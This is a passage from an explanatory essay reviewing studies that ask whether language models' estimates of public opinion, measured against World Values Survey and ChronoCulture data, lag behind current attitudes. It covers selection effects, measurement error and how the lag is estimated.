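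The comparison covers only countries that a model matched fairly well in the seventh wave, meaning that the country's alignment score with the model was within 0.02 of its score with the average human distribution. Aya 23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 had fewer than five such countries each, so Liu and colleagues left them out. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had their highest average scores with the seventh wave, and their scores varied least in that wave.

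Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the people who give feedback during tuning live now, or because social media has made recent opinions easier to collect than older ones. They tested neither explanation.

The choice of countries may have helped produce the result. Suppose a model's answers had no connection with any period, and fitted each country a little better in one wave or another by chance. Countries that the model happened to fit well in the seventh wave would be more likely to pass the filter, so their average score would be higher in that wave than in the others. Repeating the analysis with countries chosen for their fit in the fifth wave would show how much this matters.

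A model can also fit the newest survey wave best because it overshoots every wave. If 30%, 40% and 50% of a country accepted divorce in three successive waves and a model's answer is 60%, the newest wave is the closest match. A large enough skew in who writes could therefore make a model trained on old text look up to date.

### Forty countries on a map of values

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested how well four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) represent 40 countries. Each country had taken part in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and at least two of the previous three, so the surveys date from about 1999 to 2023.

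They placed countries and models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a two-axis chart that researchers often use to summarise the survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the weight people give to religion, obedience to authority and customary family norms. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance, equality and participation. A country's position depends on ten survey indicators, including the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable.

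For each indicator, Daryani and colleagues asked the models to estimate what share of adults in a particular country would choose each answer. They averaged ten replies per question and scored the result the same way as the survey. Countries lie an average of 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models placed it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the distance was 0.49 to 0.62 units, so the models draw on information about particular countries.

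The researchers then checked which of each country's surveys was closest to the model's undated answer. They excluded Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, whose positions had barely changed, leaving 36 countries. The last column of the table shows roughly the results expected from picking one of each country's surveys at random.

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3.6-Plus | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Random choice |
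|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries whose latest survey is closest | 56% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Average lag behind the latest survey, in years | 4.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.0 | just over 8 |
| Average lag, in number of surveys | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Average distance from the latest survey | 0.155 | 0.230 | 0.194 | 0.180 | |
| Average distance from the survey before it | 0.186 | 0.270 | 0.222 | 0.184 | |

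All four models come closer to the latest survey than random choice would, but not all by much. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's lag runs from 4.9 to 9.3 years, which includes the lag expected from random choice. The average lag also describes the typical country poorly. For Gemini and Qwen, the median lag is zero, and the average is higher only because a minority of countries have a closest survey that is many years old.

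### One question at a time

A country's position on the map combines answers to many questions, so opposite errors can cancel out. The ChronoCulture benchmark, which Saha and colleagues built from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, keeps the questions separate. It covers 408 questions asked in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The questions form 10,360 pairs, each matching an older and a newer year in which pollsters asked the same question in the same country.

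Saha and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each model for the distribution of answers to a survey question in a country without naming a year, then looked for the closest match among all the years in which pollsters had asked that question there. For each model they dropped the quarter of cases in which even the closest year was a poor match. Unlike the filter Liu and colleagues used, this one does not favour recent surveys.

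The newest year was the closest match in 46% to 48% of cases, the oldest in 37% or 38%, and a year in between in 16% or 17%. Saha and colleagues point out that predictions therefore match an earlier year best more than half the time.

That sounds like a lag, but random choice would give an even larger share of earlier years. For Llama-3.3-70B, Saha and colleagues calculated how often each year would come up if every available year had an equal chance:

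| Surveys available for the question | Newest year closest | Newest year by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 36.3% | 30.9% |

Slightly more than half of the cases have only two survey years. Weighting the two rows by their share of cases gives a chance rate of about 41% for the newest year and 59% for all earlier years combined. The filter keeps the same mix of cases for every model, so these rates apply to all six. The models matched the newest year 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and earlier years less often by the same amount.

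The preference for the newest year is weak partly because the models' errors are as large as the changes they would have to detect. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's typical distance from even the closest survey was 0.079 when two years were available. In 79% of all pairs, public opinion had changed by less than 0.10 between the two surveys. When opinion has hardly changed, small errors determine which year appears closest. Breaking down the undated predictions by the amount of change would be more informative than the overall percentages.

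### Why averages and counts of countries disagree

A model can be closest to the newest survey wave on average and still be closer to an older one for most countries. Suppose a model's distances from the newest surveys of three countries are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.16, and its distances from the previous surveys are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.12. The newest surveys have the lower average distance, 0.14 against 0.18, because the model is so far from the first country's previous survey, but the previous surveys are closer for the other two countries.

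For all four models that Daryani and colleagues tested, the average distance was smallest for the latest survey and grew steadily for older ones. But for two of the models, the latest survey was closest for fewer than half of the 36 countries (15 with GPT-5.5 and 13 with Claude). Liu and colleagues report averages, so their result is compatible with many individual countries being closest to an older survey.

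The findings are also closer than they look once chance is taken into account. Each study finds at least some preference for the newest survey, and none finds that models generally resemble the oldest. The studies differ mainly on whether the many matches with older surveys are evidence of old opinions or result from inaccurate estimates.

### How error produces an apparent lag

The survey that best matches a model's answer cannot be later than the most recent survey, so for an up-to-date model, error can only increase the measured lag.

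Random error can make a model's opinions appear out of date when they are not. For example, a country might have surveys from 2005, 2012 and 2017, at positions 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a line. A model's estimates centre on 0.2, the correct position for 2017, with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 24% of estimates fall between 0.05 and 0.15, closest to the 2012 survey, and count as a lag of 5 years. About 7% fall below 0.05, closest to the 2005 survey, and count as a lag of 12 years. An estimate of 0.35 is as wrong as one of 0.05, but it counts as a lag of zero because there is no later survey for it to match. The average measured lag is therefore 2 years.

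The models in the study have somewhat larger errors than this. If errors are equally likely in every direction on the map, average distances of 0.15 to 0.24 correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.12 to 0.19 along any one line. In the example, errors of that size would produce an apparent lag of 2.5 to 3.5 years. This lag would be longer if the surveys were further apart and shorter if opinion changed faster. Error could account for much of the lag of 4.5 or 4.7 years measured for Gemini and Qwen.

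It is less likely to explain all of the lag for GPT-5.5 and Claude. In the example, the latest survey would be the closest at least half the time no matter how large the error was, but it was closest for only 42% of countries with GPT-5.5 and 36% with Claude. This evidence is only suggestive. Many countries did not move in a straight line, so their latest position can lie between older ones, and with only 36 countries, the margin of error around even Claude's figure just reaches one half.

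Average distances are a better guide, because random error affects the distance from each survey about equally. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Qwen are closer on average to the latest survey than to the one before. Claude is almost equally far from both (0.180 and 0.184), as it would be if its typical answer lay halfway between them. The two surveys are about seven and a half years apart on average, so Claude's lag would be nearly four years instead of seven.

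Consistent errors can make a model's measured lag too short or too long. Most countries in the study became more secular and moved towards self-expression, so a model that places every country too far along both axes will appear current. Qwen does this, and its measured lag is almost the shortest of the four models even though it is the least accurate. Claude underestimates how much countries differ, spreading them only 65% as widely as the surveys do on the axis from traditional to secular values. It may therefore place a very secular country at a position the country held years ago simply because that position is nearer the middle.

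### The gap between the latest survey and the present

All these lags are measured from a country's latest survey, which is itself several years old. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, the latest survey dates from about 2019 on average. ChronoCulture ends in 2022, and the eighth wave of the World Values Survey had not come out when Saha and colleagues wrote their paper.

The earlier worked example of the lag formula had a delay of 7.5 years between writing and use. With that delay, a model used in late 2026 would reflect opinions from early 2019, which would match the latest survey in many countries almost perfectly. The study would record a lag of zero, even though the model was 7.5 years behind current public opinion. The formula would therefore predict a good match with the newest wave for a delay of that length, so such a match rules out only much longer delays.

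Claude's lag of 7 years, taken literally, would date its picture of the average country to about 2012, some 14 years before people used it. That is a long delay for a corpus that includes text from within a year or two of release. The text about these values may be older than the rest of the corpus. If it isn't, measurement error must account for part of the 7 years.

Reports on the surveys may also lead models to reflect older opinions. Academics have had two decades to write about the 2001 results and only a few years to write about those from 2020. A model asked to estimate public opinion could draw on reports on the older surveys, regardless of the opinions of the people who wrote the rest of its corpus.

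### Naming the year

If models have newer information that an undated question does not bring out, adding a date should bring it out. Daryani and colleagues compared models' answers for a country when the prompt did and did not include the year of its latest survey. Adding the year changed the average distance between the answers and that survey by less than 0.01 units for every model. This is partly because both prompts point to roughly the same period, but naming a recent year still does not remove the measured lag.

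Saha and colleagues tried both the older and the newer year of each pair. Depending on the model, naming a year improved 20% to 44% of the predictions, made a similar share worse, and left 11% to 54% unchanged.

The exception was questions on which opinion had changed the most, by at least 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale. On these questions, naming the older year reduced all six models' error by an average of 0.03 to 0.05. GPT-5.4's predictions improved in 64% of these cases and got worse in 29%. Naming the newer year made no consistent difference.

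This is some evidence against a long lag. If undated answers described the older period, and the models also had information about the newer one, naming the newer year should have helped more than naming the older one. Instead, the models needed a date to describe the past, which suggests that their undated answers were already closer to the recent end of the range of years they could estimate.

A prompt can easily change the date a model states, but it hardly affects the model's use of verb tense. Based on this result, estimates of public opinion seem to be closer to verb tense. However, the information may still be in the model, as Daryani and colleagues acknowledge, and a simple instruction may just be a poor way to reach it.

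### How much change the models reproduce

Asking a model about opinion on two dates also shows how much its estimates change between them. In ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand, the surveys show that opinion moved clearly in one direction. Claude typically reproduced 45% of that change, Gemini 56%, GPT-5.5 58% and Qwen 68%.

A model can understate how much opinion has changed without being out of date. Suppose acceptance of abortion in a country rose from 20% in 2000 to 40% in 2020, and a model estimates 31% for 2000 and 40% for 2020. The model reproduces only 45% of the change because its estimate for 2000 is too high, but its estimate for 2020 is correct. A model that estimated 20% for 2000 and 29% for 2020 would reproduce the same share of the change but be badly out of date.

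ChronoCulture shows the same flattening on single questions. In 80% to 87% of the pairs where opinion had changed noticeably, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the same survey. In only 9% to 15% was each prediction closer to the survey from its own year. Where opinion had changed the most, the models typically reproduced 26% to 40% of the change, even leaving out cases in which they gave identical answers for both years. (Some of the largest recorded changes may come partly from differences in how the polling was done, which a model could not be expected to reproduce.)

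For pairs with almost no change in the surveys, 30% to 36% of the models' predictions still showed noticeable change. The models therefore do not treat all opinion as fixed, but their estimates of change poorly match the questions and countries where opinion changed.

One reason could be that the models rely on a general rule that societies become more secular and tolerant. The models got the overall direction of change at least roughly right for 83% to 92% of the countries that moved, but such a rule would often give the right direction without any knowledge of a country's history. To test this, Daryani and colleagues compared each predicted step with the real change over the same years, then shuffled the steps between periods and compared them again. A model that had learned when a country changed should do worse after the shuffle. Gemini did worse, Claude did slightly worse, and GPT-5.5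 and Qwen showed no reliable difference.

The test has little power for countries with only three surveys, since they have just two steps to swap. In the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT-5.5 also did significantly better with the steps in the right order, and Qwen still did not. When the researchers left out nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini's result held.

Reversals are harder to reproduce with a general rule. The surveys show a clear change of direction in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Across the 24 combinations of these six countries and four models, the model's answers changed direction sharply at the right time in seven. In only four of those did they also cover at least half the distance the country had moved. These were GPT-5.5 for Japan and Indonesia, Claude for Japan, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe turned at the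 right time but covered only 19% of the distance.

Missed reversals could also affect models' estimates of current opinion. If a model continues a country's earlier trend after public opinion has reversed, its estimate will be further along that trend than the public is, even if its training text is fairly recent. Old text can have the same effect, as in the American example of same-sex marriage.

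Accuracy also varied by subject. Where opinion had changed strongly, Saha and colleagues found that the models got the direction right for 94% of International Social Survey Programme questions about the family, but for only 45% to 52% of those about democracy, social inequality and work. Perhaps there is more writing about how families have changed, or the change has been more uniform across countries. Predictions were also better for Western countries. On World Values Survey questions with strong change, the models were accurate about both years in 35% of Western cases, compared with 16% in the Middle East and North Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. Where opinion had been stable, they were about as accurate for the Middle East and North Africa as for the West.

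When modern models write period prose, by contrast, they tend to exaggerate the distance between past and present. Writing a nineteenth-century character is a very different task from answering an opinion poll from 2001, and the poll offers far fewer stereotypes to draw on.

### Lagging and traditional values

A model that lags behind public opinion will seem too traditional in a country that is secularising and too secular in one that is returning to tradition. Daryani and colleagues cite research by Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker on several former Soviet states that moved towards traditional and survival values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. A model that reflected such a country's values from before the collapse would make it look less traditional than it had become.

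Across their 40 countries, the most common shift was towards both secular and self-expression values. If lag were the only source of error, models should place countries too low on both axes. The table shows the average error for undated answers. A minus sign means the answers were too traditional or too close to survival values.

| Model | Traditional to secular | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|---|
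| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.047 | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.049 | +0.043 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.046 | +0.085 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.067 | +0.118 |

None of the models fits that pattern. Gemini comes closest, since it places countries slightly too far towards tradition and makes no consistent error on the other axis. Claude and GPT-5.5 place countries too far towards both tradition and self-expression, which a single delay cannot produce when countries have been moving away from tradition and towards self-expression. Qwen places countries too far in the direction of change on both axes.

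All these errors are small compared with the average country's distance from the centre of the map, which is 0.40 units. Claude's lean towards tradition is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the prompt names the year. The three models that err on self-expression do so more consistently.

The individual indicators also give little support to the idea that these models hold an old-fashioned view of the public. On a scale where 10 means "always justifiable", the models' average estimate was 4.14 for abortion and 4.32 for homosexuality. The averages among survey respondents were 3.23 and 3.58. The models also slightly underestimated the importance people give to God. The lean towards tradition seems to come partly from other questions, such as which qualities children should learn at home. The models estimated that 34.5% of people would name independence, while 49.7%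 of respondents did. (These averages do not weight every country in the same way, so they are only a rough comparison.)

The models overestimate acceptance of abortion and homosexuality, possibly because people who write about these subjects are more permissive than the rest of their country. Tuning could have the same effect. Either could partly hide a real lag on the moral questions where one would most expect to see it. The earlier finding that models lean towards younger people's values is consistent with this, though it comes from older models.

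### Population estimates and default answers

Both of the 2026 studies asked models to estimate a population's opinions, not to give their own. The percentages that Liu and colleagues collected are probably population estimates too. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) also concerns estimates of other people's views, in this case predictions of favourability in the 2024 American presidential election.

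A model's estimates of public opinion and its default answers can come from different periods. A model might learn from a 2020 survey report that 40% of a country accepts abortion, yet give a default answer that reflects essays from the 1990s. Or tuning might bring its default answers up to date while its estimate of public opinion remains old. In the earlier example of sex between unmarried adults, the default answer of Anthropic's 2023 model was more permissive than American opinion, whereas a simple lag would have made it less permissive.

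The prompt that mentions only "a population of adults" comes closer to a default answer. Given this prompt, all four models answered much as they did for Argentina and Uruguay, and for three of them the United States was also among the five closest countries. But the model is still estimating what a group would answer, and the researchers used this prompt to measure the effect of naming a country, not to find which year's opinions the answers match best.

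The comparison of Talkie's moral judgements with old polls used a model's own judgements, but it was very small and did not involve a modern model. In a stronger test, researchers would repeatedly ask current base and tuned models for their own views, without naming a population, on questions that pollsters in one country have repeated for decades. The test should include some questions on which acceptance has risen and some on which it has fallen, to help separate lag from writer skew.

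Suppose public acceptance has risen by 1 percentage point a year on one question and fallen by 1 point a year on another. A model's acceptance is level with the public's on the first question and 16 points higher on the second. If the writer skew is the same on both, the lag formula gives a skew of 8 points and a delay of 8 years. The skew cancels the lag on the first question and adds to it on the second. A usable estimate would need a few dozen questions with different trends. Comparing the model with a poll from the same month would also avoid having to choose the closest of three or four old surveys.
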